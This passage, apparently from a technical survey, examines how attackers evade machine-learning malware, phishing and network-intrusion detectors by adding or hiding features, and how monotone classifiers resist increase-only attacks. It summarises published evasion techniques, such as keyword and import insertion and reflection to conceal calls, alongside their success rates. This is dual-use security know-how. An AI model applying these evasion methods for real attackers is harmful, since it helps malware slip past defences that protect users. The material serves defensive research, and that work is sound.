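An experiment by Biggio and colleagues is a good early example of this restriction. They took 500 malicious PDFs from a public collection and 500 legitimate ones from the web, and split them at random into training and test sets five times. Each feature was the count of one keyword, and each run used about 100 keywords. They capped every count at 100, close to the 95th percentile, to limit the influence of unusual files. The attacker could only add keywords, and the L1 budget, which ranged from 0 to 50, limited the total number of additions. For each budget, they measured the share of malicious files that passed as legitimate when the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate files.

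A linear support vector machine (SVM), which multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results, failed almost every time after attackers added 5 to 10 keywords. Changing how strongly training penalised errors made no real difference. An SVM with a curved decision boundary took somewhat more keywords to evade. Attacks that used a surrogate trained on only 100 files, instead of the detector's own weights, worked nearly as well.

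The linear case shows why the restriction gave so little protection. Training assigns negative weights to keywords that are more common in legitimate files, and an increase-only attacker can lower the score by adding any of them, as with feature b in the earlier two-count example. In most runs the best keyword was /Linearized, which marks a file arranged for fast viewing over the web, and the attack inserted it repeatedly. A normal PDF needs this keyword only once, so a detector could have recorded its presence instead of its count. Repeating the keyword would then not have lowered the score further, but the attacker would have moved on to the next keyword.

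The corpus was small, and its two halves came from different places, so some of the weights may reflect how the files were collected. But the basic weakness does not depend on this corpus. An ordinary classifier learns which features suggest that a file is legitimate, and an attacker who can add those features can evade it without deleting anything. Only a monotone classifier rules this out by design, because additions can never lower its score.

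Dautartas and colleagues found the same weakness in a detector with many more features. It combined random forests and logistic regression, and used 2,713 yes-or-no features, one for each function that a program might import, taken from 3,799 Windows programs. They trained a generative model to choose which missing imports to add so that a piece of malware would resemble a particular kind of legitimate software, such as office tools. They compared this method with adding that category's most common imports and with adding imports at random. The table gives the percentage of malware that the detector still caught, averaged over 20 runs.

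| Imports added | Chosen by the model | Most common in the category | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| 5 | 75.0 | 83.7 | 87.2 |
| 20 | 30.0 | 69.0 | 87.2 |
| 50 | 5.4 | 49.5 | 85.3 |

Random additions had almost no effect, so a test that used them would have made the detector look safe. The result for 20 chosen imports varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. When Dautartas and colleagues altered real files and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs many commercial scanners, the number of scanners that flagged a file fell by 54.5% on average.

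Adding randomly chosen features to malware can work if the attacker takes them from a harmless app. Dillon (2020), in *Feature-level Malware Obfuscation in Deep Learning*, did this with a harmless Android app, and the share of malware that evaded detection rose steeply. Features from such an app are much more likely to suggest legitimacy than features drawn from the whole list.

### Adding network traffic

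In *FENCE*, Chernikova and Oprea (2019) applied the restriction to a neural network that looked for botnet infections on a university network. The detector summarised each machine's traffic on 17 network ports in 756 features, such as the total, smallest and largest number of bytes per connection. The attacker controlled an infected machine and could add connections but not delete any, and could therefore change only 432 of the features.

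At each step, the attack picks the feature with the largest gradient and finds the other features that depend on it. It changes one representative feature, such as the number of packets sent on a port, and updates the rest to match. If the new row exceeds the L2 budget, the attack halves the change and tries again. At an L2 distance of 16, 99% of the infected machines' rows evaded the detector. At distances above 10, every successful attack needed at most 12 new connections.

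Twelve connections can carry a lot of traffic. In Chernikova and Oprea's example, a connection has 87 packets of 1,292 bytes each. If all twelve match it, the attacker sends 1,044 extra packets, or about 1.3 megabytes. Most machines can still send that easily, though it would be more conspicuous on a quiet network.

Pashamokhtari and colleagues tried a harder version in which the attack consists of added traffic. They recorded traffic from nine household devices in 2020 and trained tree ensembles on the devices' normal behaviour. Every minute, the detector predicts from 16 packet and byte counts which device produced the traffic, and raises an alarm if too few trees agree. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends forged requests to a device so that its replies flood a victim elsewhere. A thousand such packets make a smart plug's traffic look abnormal, and the attacker cannot remove them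 without giving up the flood. Instead, the attacker adds other packets, such as name lookups and clock requests, until enough trees agree again. These extra packets increased the traffic of one kind of flood by 2% and that of another by 14%.

Increases alone could not disguise some devices. A tree may accept traffic as a camera's only if a certain count stays below a limit, and if the camera's count is already past that limit, the attacker can't lower it. In the live test, this protected a Samsung camera. For a Philips light bulb, the search went through the trees in 20 different orders and found no disguise, but it never backtracks within an order, so it may have missed some.

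The paper's defence exploits the attacker's reliance on additions. Many leaves have no upper limit on some of the counts, so Pashamokhtari and colleagues capped each leaf at the highest values seen in training and treated anything above them as malicious. The patched detector caught 92% of the disguised attacks. It caught every large flood but only 63% of the small floods of one type, because a small flood can fit within a device's normal range.

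### Seventeen features out of 2,381

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, from August 2026, still applies the restriction to the 17 changeable features of BODMAS, a dataset of Windows programs. On Androzoo, a dataset of Android apps, any of the 16,978 features can go from 0 to 1, but the attack changes only a limited number, chosen from those that seem most informative. The attacker knows a tenth of the training data, trains a surrogate model on it, and computes a single change to apply to every piece of malware.

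| Dataset | Largest change allowed | Malware labelled benign |
|---|---|---|
| BODMAS | 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 77.7% |
| BODMAS | 0.5 | 97.6% |
| BODMAS | 0.75 | 100% |
| Androzoo | 50 features, from 200 candidates | 72.1% |
| Androzoo | 100 features, from 200 candidates | 74.3% |
| Androzoo | 200 features, from 1,000 candidates | 98.3% |
| Androzoo | 500 features, from 1,000 candidates | 98.9% |

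The BODMAS figures are striking because the attacker could change less than 1% of the features, could only raise them, and had to use the same change for every file. Evidently, an attacker who can freely raise a few features can evade a classifier that relies on them. On Androzoo, the choice of candidates seems to have mattered more than the number of changes, because doubling the changes from 50 to 100 hardly helped.

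The study also added a second defence, a drift detector, which sends the files least like the training data to a human analyst. Against one such detector, CADE, larger increases sometimes made the attack less successful, because very high values looked unlike anything in the training data and the detector flagged them. An attacker who knew about the detector could stop at a smaller change, so a larger budget does not reduce the risk.

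### Features that fall when content is added

Most of the features so far have been counts. An attacker who adds objects or packets cannot lower their count, but can lower the proportions and averages that many tables also contain.

The second detector in *FENCE* judges web domains partly by the fraction of connections that return each type of content. Suppose a malicious domain has received 10 connections, of which 8 returned nothing and 2 returned a web page. The attacker arranges 30 more connections that return web pages.

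| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Connections with no content | 8 | 8 |
| Connections with a web page | 2 | 32 |
| All connections | 10 | 40 |
| Fraction with no content | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Fraction with a web page | 0.2 | 0.8 |

No count has fallen, but the suspicious fraction is a quarter of what it was. In general, if k of n connections are suspicious and the attacker adds m harmless ones, the fraction becomes k/(n + m). To lower it to a target t, the attacker needs k/t − n additions, which here is 8/0.2 − 10 = 30. Each addition brings the fraction closer to zero, but it never reaches zero.

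The increase-only rule fails for these columns because their fractions must add up to 1, so none can rise unless another falls. A test that applied the rule would allow no change to columns that the attacker can change a lot, and would therefore understate the risk.

Adding a packet can also lower an average. If a flow has packets of 600, 900 and 1,500 bytes, the average is 1,000. Adding a packet of 200 bytes lowers the average to 800 and the minimum from 600 to 200, while the maximum stays the same. Some maximums can fall too. If packets leave at 0, 2 and 10 seconds, the longest gap is 8 seconds, but an extra packet at 6 seconds cuts it to 4.

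These features are common in network data. Of the 42 features that Zaro lets the attacker change, 27 are averages, minimums, rates or measures of spread, all of which can fall when the attacker adds packets. This does not affect Zaro's results, because it allowed changes in both directions. But a tester running an increase-only version of the experiment could not simply forbid decreases in every column.

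Static malware detectors have the same difficulty with byte histograms, which record the share of a file taken up by each of the 256 possible byte values. Appending zeros raises the share of zeros and lowers all the others. It also changes the file's entropy, a measure of how evenly the byte values are spread, given by H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each value. Encrypted content uses all values about equally, so its entropy is close to the maximum of 8 bits. If the attacker doubles the length of such a file with zeros, the entropy falls to about 5 bits. A detector that treats high entropy as a sign of hidden code would then rate the file as less suspicious, although the hidden code is still there.

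Applying the rule to the underlying counts and computing the other columns from them avoids this problem. Chernikova and Oprea do this in their attack, assuming that the attacker adds events to the log but never deletes any. When they ran the Carlini and Wagner attack without recomputing the dependent columns, it produced a domain with 233.56 connections from a single address but an average of 59.94 connections per address. Correcting those columns after the attack finished left only 2 successes among 412 domains. Updating them at every step gave a success rate of 98.3% at the same maximum distance.

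A monotone classifier needs the same care, because its guarantee covers only columns that the attacker really cannot lower.

### Phishing, where attackers remove suspicious signs

Phishing sites often contain signs of phishing that their owners can remove. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker who does this. Its dataset describes 11,055 websites by 30 features, each of which is −1 if it suggests phishing, 0 if it is neutral and +1 if it suggests a legitimate site. The attacker can only increase a feature's value.

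This attacker is increase-only, but an increase here means removing or repairing something, such as replacing a suspicious link. If the columns had counted suspicious signs instead, the same attacker could only have lowered them. The direction of the rule depends on how the designer coded the feature, so a tester has to find out what a higher number means before deciding whether the attacker can produce it.

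Raising a number can also take a long time. Allagan and colleagues weight each change by how long it takes, counting anything the attacker can do within a day as one unit.

| Type of feature | Examples | −1 to 0 | 0 to +1 | −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | links, forms, security certificate | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Domain | length of registration, Google listing | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | age of domain, visitor traffic | 4 | 4 | 8 |

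A stricter version forbids changing any infrastructure feature to +1. This seems reasonable for short campaigns, as an attacker cannot make a domain older overnight. Without such a limit, the attack in *FENCE* raised one domain's registration age from 349 to 3,616. If the unit is days, the attacker would have to wait almost nine years. Chernikova and Oprea acknowledge the cost and suggest holding the feature constant if the cost is too high.

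Allagan and colleagues find the evasion cost with a shortest-path search like the one Kulynych and colleagues ran on Twitter bots, but without an estimate of the remaining cost. At each step, the search tests the lowest-cost row it has reached but not yet tested. If the classifier still flags that row, the search adds every row that one more change can reach. For a site with a bad certificate and a new domain, it tries a neutral certificate at a cost of 1, then a good certificate at 2, and a neutral domain age only at 4. Because the search tests rows in order of cost, the first one that evades the classifier has the lowest cost. The search stops at a budget of 18.

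They tested logistic regression and three tree ensembles on 300 phishing sites that all four had caught.

| Features used | Costs | Median evasion cost | Sites with no evasion within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | standard or strict | 2 | 0% |
| 8, mostly infrastructure, plus the certificate | standard | 2 | 0% |
| Same 8 | strict | 2 | 0% for logistic regression, 17% to 19% for the ensembles |
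| 7 surface features | standard | 1 | 0% |

With all 30 features, the models were 92.7% to 96.5% accurate on unaltered sites, but the median attacker needed only two units of effort to evade any of them. Three features accounted for 78% to 98% of the changes. For boosted trees, these were the page's links, its certificate and the destination of its forms. A free certificate takes less than a day to obtain, which explains why models using a set of eight supposedly robust features were no harder to evade. Under the strict costs, the ensembles could protect mainly sites that already had a good certificate, where the attacker had no low-effort improvement left to make.

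Allagan and colleagues conclude that the features and the cost of changing them limit robustness, whatever the model. Their proof shows only that if a classifier accepts many phishing sites after one low-cost change, those sites can evade it at low cost. It doesn't show that every classifier must have this weakness. A model that didn't use links, forms and certificates could not be evaded by changing them, though it would probably be less accurate on ordinary sites. The dataset is also old, as they acknowledge, and lacks many signals that current detectors use.

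Their attacker can't add anything that makes the page look worse in one column to make it look better in another, and can't exploit errors in how the detector reads a page. Either ability would allow more changes, so the true costs are at most those in the table if the individual prices are right.

### Attackers who can delete

Research on malware evasion has not always restricted attackers to increase-only changes. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) distinguishes an attacker who can only add features to Android apps from a stronger one who can also remove features from the program code. It describes adding features as generally safe and removing them as more complicated, but not impossible. In 2020, Dillon still assumed that malware could only add permissions and calls to system functions, not hide existing ones.

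Attackers can often hide such calls from a detector that reads a file without running it. *PAD* (2023) gives the example of malware that sends a text message. Normally the code names the function for sending messages directly. With a technique called reflection, the program instead looks the function up by name while it is running. The direct call disappears from the code, so the feature falls from 1 to 0, but the message still goes out. *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (2020) combines reflection with encryption of the name, and notes that its attacker can therefore make more changes than those in two earlier studies, who could only turn zeros into ones.

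To lower a feature, the attacker only has to stop the detector from counting the function behind it. This undermines the usual argument for the increase-only restriction, which assumes that the attacker would have to delete the function.

In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) attack Android detectors by both adding and hiding features. They use reflection, rename parts of the app and encrypt its web addresses. Their method keeps a table of each edit's effect on each feature, with +1 for adding it, −1 for hiding it and 0 for no effect. One edit can affect several features. In their example, hiding one suspicious feature adds another, so the score does not fall, and a different edit works better. The altered apps set off about half as many scanners on VirusTotal as the originals.

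Scano and colleagues also question whether adding features is as safe as the rule implies. Attacks that transplant code from harmless apps bring in a lot of other code too, and the resulting app often fails to build. An increase-only attacker may therefore be unable to add one feature without adding several others, some of which may raise the score.

Some parts of a Windows program file are unnecessary. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes a tool, MAB-Malware, that can erase a program's digital signature, checksum and debugging information, and replace instructions with equivalent ones. An attacker who has the source code can remove much more by rebuilding the program without any feature that the attack doesn't need. The author of a malicious PDF can also put the exploit into a new, smaller document instead of editing the old one. The count in an existing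 file is not a lower limit for these attackers, because they don't have to start from that file.

Researchers differ on network traffic too. The attack in *PLAA* (2026) only lengthens packets' headers and contents, whereas *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026) also lets the attacker compress data to send fewer bytes. An attacker can't lower the totals for a minute that has already passed, but may be able to send less in the next one if the attack still works at a slower pace. This is hard to do in a flood, which depends on high volume, but someone stealing files can spread the transfer over a week.

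## Monotone classifiers as a defence against increase-only attackers

The score of a monotone classifier never falls when a feature rises, which removes the weakness that increase-only attackers exploit in ordinary classifiers.

### The guarantee

Write x ≤ x′ if no feature of x′ is lower than the same feature of x. A classifier is monotone if x ≤ x′ always implies g(x) ≤ g(x′). Suppose it flags every row with a score of at least t, and that it flags the malicious row x. The proof that an increase-only attacker cannot evade it is short:

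1. Every row x′ that the attacker can reach from x satisfies x ≤ x′.
2. The classifier is monotone, so g(x′) ≥ g(x).
3. Since g(x) ≥ t, it follows that g(x′) ≥ t, and the classifier flags x′ too.

The guarantee holds for increases of any size, whether fractional or whole-number, because the proof relies on neither a budget nor whole numbers. It also holds whatever the attacker knows. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, assume an attacker who knows the classifier and all its parameters.

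The guarantee covers only malicious rows that the classifier detects before any attack. If the classifier initially misses 38 of 100 malicious rows, the worst-case risk over all 100 is 38% at every budget. A classifier that never flags anything is also monotone, so the guarantee's usefulness depends on the classifier's detection rate.

The same argument works if the attacker can raise some features and lower others, as long as the designer sets a condition for each feature separately.

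| What the attacker can do to the feature | Condition on the score |
|---|---|
| Only raise it | must not fall when the feature rises |
| Only lower it | must not rise when the feature rises |
| Neither | none |
| Both | must not depend on the feature |

Incer and colleagues set a feature to 1 when a trusted company's digital signature is missing. An attacker can remove a signature but would struggle to obtain one, so they can only raise the feature. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) note that fake Twitter accounts cost more when they have many followers, and suggest requiring that the spam score never rise with the number of followers. A spammer who wants a lower score then has to pay for followers.

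### What a monotone classifier gives up

The earlier two-feature detector, which flags a row when a − 0.4b − 1.5 exceeds 0, is not monotone because b has a negative weight. An attacker starting from the malicious row at a = 3 and b = 2 could therefore evade it by raising b.

Suppose a legitimate row has a = 3 and b = 5. The original detector scores it at −0.5 and lets it pass. Any monotone classifier on these two features, including a nonlinear one, must score it at least as high as the malicious row, because a is the same and b is higher. Any threshold that catches the malicious row therefore also flags the legitimate one. The difference in b helps separate the two rows only if attackers don't fake it.

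A monotone classifier makes at least one error on any pair in which the legitimate row is at least as high as the malicious row in every feature. Its designer can reduce the number of such pairs by recording more features. For example, a monotone classifier could separate the two rows if a new feature recorded a suspicious keyword that only the malicious row contained.

### How to build a monotone classifier

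A linear classifier is monotone if none of its weights is negative. For boosted trees, the training software has to ensure that when a tree splits on a feature, the branch for higher values doesn't get a lower output than the branch for lower values. Later splits could reverse that order, so XGBoost also passes limits down the tree that keep every output on the lower branch at or below every output on the higher one. The sum of monotone trees is also monotone. The earlier two-tree detector, which an attacker could evade with a value between 4 and 4.5, breaks the rule for splits because the first tree's output falls from +2 to −1 when x passes 4.

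A neural network is monotone if all its weights are non-negative and its activation functions never decrease. Increasing an input can then never lower the network's output. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, notes that training such a network on yes-or-no features is equivalent to learning a monotone Boolean function, which can combine features with "and" and "or" but not with "not". Kouzemtchenko also tries softer limits on the weights to recover some of the accuracy lost to the non-negative restriction. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports that non-negative weights reduced evasions to almost 0% for malware and exactly 0% for spam.

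The restriction to non-negative weights has to cover every layer. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) applied it to only the last layer of an Android malware detector. An attacker who knew the model still evaded it every time, because added features could lower the values that reached the last layer. The restriction also reduced the detector's F1 score from 37.5% to 17.5%.

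Maximum pooling is useful when items have different numbers of parts, such as logs with different numbers of lines. The model computes a list of numbers for each part and keeps the largest value in each position. Adding a part can raise these maximums but cannot lower them, whereas it could lower an average.

Chen, Liao and colleagues use a more general method that does not depend on the signs of the weights. They train a classifier made of logical rules, then run a program that either proves the required property or finds a pair of inputs that violates it. In their example, a detector of web pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency gives a page with one background process a higher score than an otherwise identical page with three. They retrain the classifier with the added condition that the page with three processes must score at least as high as the page with one, and repeat the check and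 retraining until the proof succeeds.

This method can also enforce other properties, such as a limit on how much any one feature can change the score, which helps with features that the attacker can move in both directions. A Twitter spam account detector that satisfied five properties at once had a detection rate 5.4% lower than ordinary XGBoost and a false-positive rate 0.1% higher.

### Windows programs and the cost in detection

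Incer and colleagues tested this defence on 1.1 million Windows programs that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014. They counted a program as malware if at least four antivirus products flagged it. The original dataset had about 200,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether a program imports a certain function or opens a certain file. They removed the features that an attacker can easily switch both on and off, such as the network addresses that a program contacts, which left about 100,000.

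They also redesigned some features so that an attacker could not lower them easily:

- A program can load a function when it starts or while it is running, and an attacker can swap one for the other. They merged the two into one feature.
- Packers are tools that hide a program's contents. An attacker can switch packers, so one feature records whether the program uses any packer at all.
- They replaced the number of files that a program opens with a series of yes-or-no features, such as whether it opens at least 32.

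For each of five dates, they trained a monotone version of XGBoost on 500,000 earlier scans and tested it on the next 40,000. On average, it detected 61.9% of malware with a false-positive rate of 1.0%, while ordinary XGBoost using all the features detected 74.6% with a false-positive rate of 0.9%. The gap in detection ranged from 8 percentage points for July 2013 to 20 for June 2014.

Incer and colleagues call the average difference of about 13 points the cost of security. But the monotone classifier also had half as many features, so this figure combines the effects of the constraint and of discarding features. Training an ordinary classifier on the reduced feature set would separate the two effects.

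They also built a combined detector that flags a program if either classifier does. An attacker who adds features to a program may evade the ordinary classifier, but the combined detector will still flag the program if the monotone classifier flagged the original. The table averages the results over the five dates.

| Detector | Malware caught without an attack | Malware caught whatever the attacker adds | False positives |
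|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | no guarantee | 0.9% |
| Monotone | 61.9% | 61.9% | 1.0% |
| Combined | 75.2% | 56.0% | 1.0% |

The combined detector caught as much malware as the ordinary one and kept most of the guarantee. The guaranteed share is below 61.9% because the two classifiers split the false-positive allowance, so the monotone one needs a stricter threshold. The combination looks clearly better than either classifier alone for an operator who expects only some attackers to adapt.

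All these guarantees assume that Incer and colleagues sorted the features correctly. Their classifier offers no guarantee against an attacker who can hide an import or a file operation, and they describe their aim as making evasion harder.

### Detecting malware while it runs

Monotonicity is also useful for detectors that watch a program as it runs. Such a detector scores a growing log of the program's actions and stops the program as soon as the score crosses a threshold. If a harmless program's score crosses the threshold at any moment, the detector stops it by mistake, even if later actions would have shown that it was harmless.

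In *Monotonic Models for Real-Time Dynamic Malware Detection*, Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2018) modified a detector so that a new line in the log could never lower the score. They replaced the weights with their absolute values, used only maximum pooling, and changed how the detector extracted patterns of behaviour from the log. They used 2.9 million logs for training and 1.2 million for testing.

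They measured ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious log scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. For real-time detection, each log's score was the highest it reached at any point.

| Model | Complete logs | Real time |
|---|---|---|
| Not monotone | 0.999998 | 0.511 |
| Monotone, linear | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Monotone, deep network | 0.992 | 0.992 |
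| Monotone, min-max network | 0.994 | 0.994 |

A min-max network combines several monotone linear functions by taking minimums and maximums. The monotone models have the same result in both columns because their scores are always highest at the end of the log.

On complete logs, the best monotone model misranked about 0.6% of pairs, roughly 3,000 times as many as the ordinary model. In real time, the ordinary model did little better than guessing. Chistyakov and colleagues explain that it had learned to rely on many signs of harmless behaviour, which may appear only later in the log.

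The real-time figure for the ordinary model comes from a random sample of 1,000 logs, and the model had trained only on complete ones. Training it on partial logs might help, but Chistyakov and colleagues point out that these have no clear label, since malware may wait a long time before doing anything harmful. In one example, the monotone model's score for a ransomware program crossed the threshold after about 350 events. Stopping the program then would have saved the files it had not yet encrypted.

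### PDF files and attackers who also delete

*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compares monotone boosted trees with neural networks trained to withstand particular changes. A PDF's objects form a tree, and each of the 3,514 features records whether a certain path exists in that tree. The tree has up to 42 branches directly under its root, such as the pages and the metadata. The study limits how many of these branches an attacker may change, however many features each one contains.

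One way to train a robust network is to calculate how high and low its output could go under any allowed change to a training file, then reduce the worst-case error as well as the error on the original file. The same kind of calculation can prove that no allowed change to a test file evades the trained network.

The table gives the percentage of malicious test files for which such a proof exists. For the monotone classifier, the proofs use its monotonicity instead.

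| Model | False positives | Delete in one branch | Delete in two | Insert in one | Insert anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90.3 | 49.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Monotone, 100 trees | 1.78% | 7.7 | 0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Robust network, one-branch changes | 0.56% | 99.7 | 85.3 | 91.9 | 0 |
| Robust network, one-branch changes and unlimited insertions | 1.89% | 99.0 | 58.6 | 99.0 | 89.0 |

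The monotone classifier did best on insertions, as its guarantee suggests. Chen and colleagues used its overall test accuracy, 99.0%, as the insertion figure. Its false-positive rate and the size of the test set imply that it caught about 99.7% of malicious files, so the 99.0% figure slightly understates its guaranteed performance against insertions. But an attacker who deleted one branch could evade it with more than 90% of files. A monotone classifier relies entirely on signs of malice, so removing a few of them may be enough to evade it.

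Monotonicity reduced detection much less here than in the Windows study. Chen and colleagues note that their dataset was much smaller. The main drawback was an increase in false alarms, from about 2 to about 48 among the 2,698 harmless test files.

Chen and colleagues also tested attackers not bound by any of these limits. The exact search that Kantchelian and colleagues developed for tree ensembles got every malicious file past the monotone classifiers by changing at most 15 features. But when Chen and colleagues turned the altered rows back into PDFs, none still worked, because the search had deleted the exploit.

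They then designed an attack that moves the exploit to another place in the document and deletes other objects, while checking that the file remains malicious. It evaded the monotone classifier for every file tested and needed at most 10 feature changes. A similar attack adapted to the first robust network needed at least 263 changes for every file. After three weeks, an attack adapted to the second robust network had failed on 44% of files.

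Robust training did not always give better protection. When the attacker inserted malicious content into a harmless PDF instead of altering a malicious one, the monotone classifier detected 48.8% of the resulting files, the first robust network detected none, and the second detected 50.8%. The second robust network therefore seems the safest of the three against attackers who can both add and delete content, and it raises about as many false alarms as the monotone classifier. However, the monotone classifier has the stronger guarantee against attackers who can only add content.

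### Feature extraction has to be monotone too

The guarantee concerns rows of numbers, but an attacker edits programs. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, extend it to cover the step from one to the other. Let φ(P) be the row that the detector computes from program P, and write P ≤ P′ if the attacker can turn P into P′ with the edits available to them. The whole detector is safe if two conditions hold:

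- Feature extraction is monotone, so P ≤ P′ implies φ(P) ≤ φ(P′).
- The classifier is monotone.

Together, these conditions imply g(φ(P)) ≤ g(φ(P′)), so no sequence of these edits can lower the score. The first condition does not hold for features that are proportions or averages, because these can fall when an attacker adds content.

Gimenez and colleagues tested what happens when it fails by running eight attacks on 200 malicious Windows programs, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. They used two sets of features. The first was EMBER, a standard collection of several thousand that includes the shares of different byte values. The second had 40 features that they chose because an attacker without the source code would find them hard to lower. The table gives ROC AUC as a percentage and the share of programs that no attack disguised.

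| Model | AUC, 40 features | Not evaded | AUC, EMBER | Not evaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9 | 100% | 91.6 | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0 | 100% | 87.4 | 71.5% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3 | 99.0% | 97.5 | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2 | 100% | 92.7 | 73.5% |

On EMBER, the monotone models were slightly easier to evade than the ordinary ones, so monotonicity gave no protection when the attacker could lower inputs. On the 40 features, nothing evaded the monotone models, but the ordinary models resisted evasion almost as well, so most of the measured improvement came from the choice of features. The ordinary models also ranked programs far more accurately. However, only the monotone models are proven to resist increase-only attacks, and a stronger attack might still evade the ordinary ones.

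#### Every robust detector as a monotone one

Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any robust detector can be written as a monotone classifier on transformed features. They order the rows by the detector's own score. A transformation T replaces each row with its position in that order, and a function h maps each position back to one representative row with the same score. The classifier g(h(·)) is monotone, because a later position means a higher score. Applying it to T(φ(P)) gives the same score as the original detector.

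This construction works for any classifier, robust or not. Robustness is needed to show that the attacker's edits cannot lower the transformed feature, but the published proof of this has a gap. It defines a detector as robust if edits never change its decision from malicious to benign, but then assumes that edits never lower its score. With a threshold of 0.5, an edit that lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.8 is consistent with the definition but violates the assumption.

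Every robust detector can be written as a monotone classifier that makes the same decisions. The transformed feature is the detector's own decision, which is 1 if it flags the program and 0 otherwise. Robustness means that no edit can change this feature from 1 to 0, and a classifier that flags a program exactly when this feature is 1 is monotone.

The result suggests that monotone classifiers lose accuracy because of the features they receive, and that better features could in principle make them as accurate as any robust detector. The proof does not show how to find those features, because its construction starts from a detector that is already robust.

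#### Learning the transformation from attacks

Gimenez and colleagues therefore try to learn a transformation from examples. Suppose an attacker can replace a call to CreateFile with one to CreateFileEx. This lowers the first count by 1 and raises the second by 1, so it can evade a monotone classifier that uses the two counts separately, but not one that uses their sum, which stays the same. Incer and colleagues did much the same by hand when they merged the two ways of loading a function.

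ERDALT puts a linear layer in front of a monotone network. Training pushes the layer to give only non-negative outputs for the feature changes seen in example attacks. The detector is robust if every edit causes one of a finite list of changes and the layer satisfies this condition for all of them. Because the layer is linear, its output for the total change is the sum of its outputs for the individual edits, which are all non-negative.

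In practice, the list includes only attacks the designer has seen. With 1,033 example attacks, ERDALT reached an AUC of 93.0% on EMBER, and 96.0% of programs withstood all the test attacks. The monotone network without the linear layer scored 87.4% and 71.5%.

A simpler method worked at least as well. Gimenez and colleagues removed every feature whose value decreased in any example attack, then trained an ordinary random forest on the rest. The forest had an AUC of 95.2%, and no test attack evaded it. But an ordinary forest can still treat an added feature as a sign of legitimacy, so other attacks might evade it.

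### Maximum pooling on Android apps

In a November 2026 paper, Herzog and colleagues try to reduce the loss of accuracy by constraining less of the model. Their detector, MalSets, treats an Android app as a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. A network turns each string into a list of 200 numbers, maximum pooling combines the lists, and a final layer computes the score.

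A smaller example with two numbers per string shows why this helps. Suppose a suspicious permission has the numbers (0.9, 0.1), and the attacker adds a harmless string with (−0.6, 0.7). The final score is twice the first combined number plus half the second, minus 1.

| How the model combines strings | Numbers after the addition | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (0.3, 0.8) | 0.85 | 0.00 |
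| Maximum | (0.9, 0.7) | 0.85 | 1.15 |

An ordinary neural network on yes-or-no features adds them up in its first layer, so harmless features can cancel suspicious ones. Maximum pooling prevents this but isn't enough by itself. If the final layer gave the second number a weight of −2 instead of 0.5, the added string would lower the score from 0.6 to −0.6. MalSets therefore requires non-negative weights in the final layer. The network that processes each string needs no restriction, because an added string does not change the numbers for the other strings.

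MalSets also needs no fixed list of features, because its general text encoder can turn any string into numbers, including one that first appears after training. Most Android detectors record only strings from a list chosen in training, often 10,000 of them. In this dataset, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had never appeared in the training year.

#### Accuracy over 30 months

Herzog and colleagues used 224,965 apps from Google Play, about a tenth of them malware. They trained each detector on apps from 2021 and tested it on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Every month, they updated the detector with the correct labels for 400 new apps, usually the ones it was least certain about. The table compares the F1 scores of ordinary and monotone versions of five detectors without attacks.

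| Detector | Ordinary | Monotone | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5% | 23.6% | 22.8% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 37.2% |
| Neural network | 37.5% | 13.1% | 64.9% |
| Maximum pooling, 10,000 strings | 42.9% | 35.0% | 18.4% |
| Maximum pooling, all strings (MalSets) | 48.1% | 38.4% | 20.2% |

MalSets was by far the most accurate of the established monotone designs and slightly better than the ordinary neural network. But it still lost 9.7 points because of the constraint, compared with 6.9 for the linear detector. It improves on earlier monotone detectors largely because it starts from a better model, and an operator who doesn't expect additive attacks would do better with the unconstrained version.

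The text encoder may matter less than the pooling. A monotone model with maximum pooling and a fixed list of 100,000 strings, but no text encoder, scored 40.5%. This was slightly higher than MalSets, but the model's confidence predicted its errors less reliably.

#### Results under attack

The attackers could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious one. The five attacks ranged from choosing the code at random to a search by an attacker who knew the whole model. None of them evaded any fully monotone detector, as the proof requires. After changes by the attacker who knew the model, almost every ordinary detector missed at least 95.7% of the malware it had caught before. The F1 score of the ordinary version of MalSets fell from 48.1% to 2.3%.

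The advantage was much smaller when the altered apps were also used in the monthly updates. When attackers stopped as soon as an app evaded the detector, the ordinary version of MalSets recovered to 36.7%, close to the monotone version's 38.4%. When they continued until the detector was also confident enough not to select the app for labelling, the ordinary version scored 30.3%, and the best ordinary detector, DRMD, scored 34.1%. Regular retraining therefore provides some protection, but people must label attacked apps every month, and many attacks succeed in the meantime.

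Herzog and colleagues don't address attackers who remove or hide malicious features. They also warn that monotonicity doesn't prevent poisoning, in which an attacker might add malicious features to harmless apps that later enter the training data.

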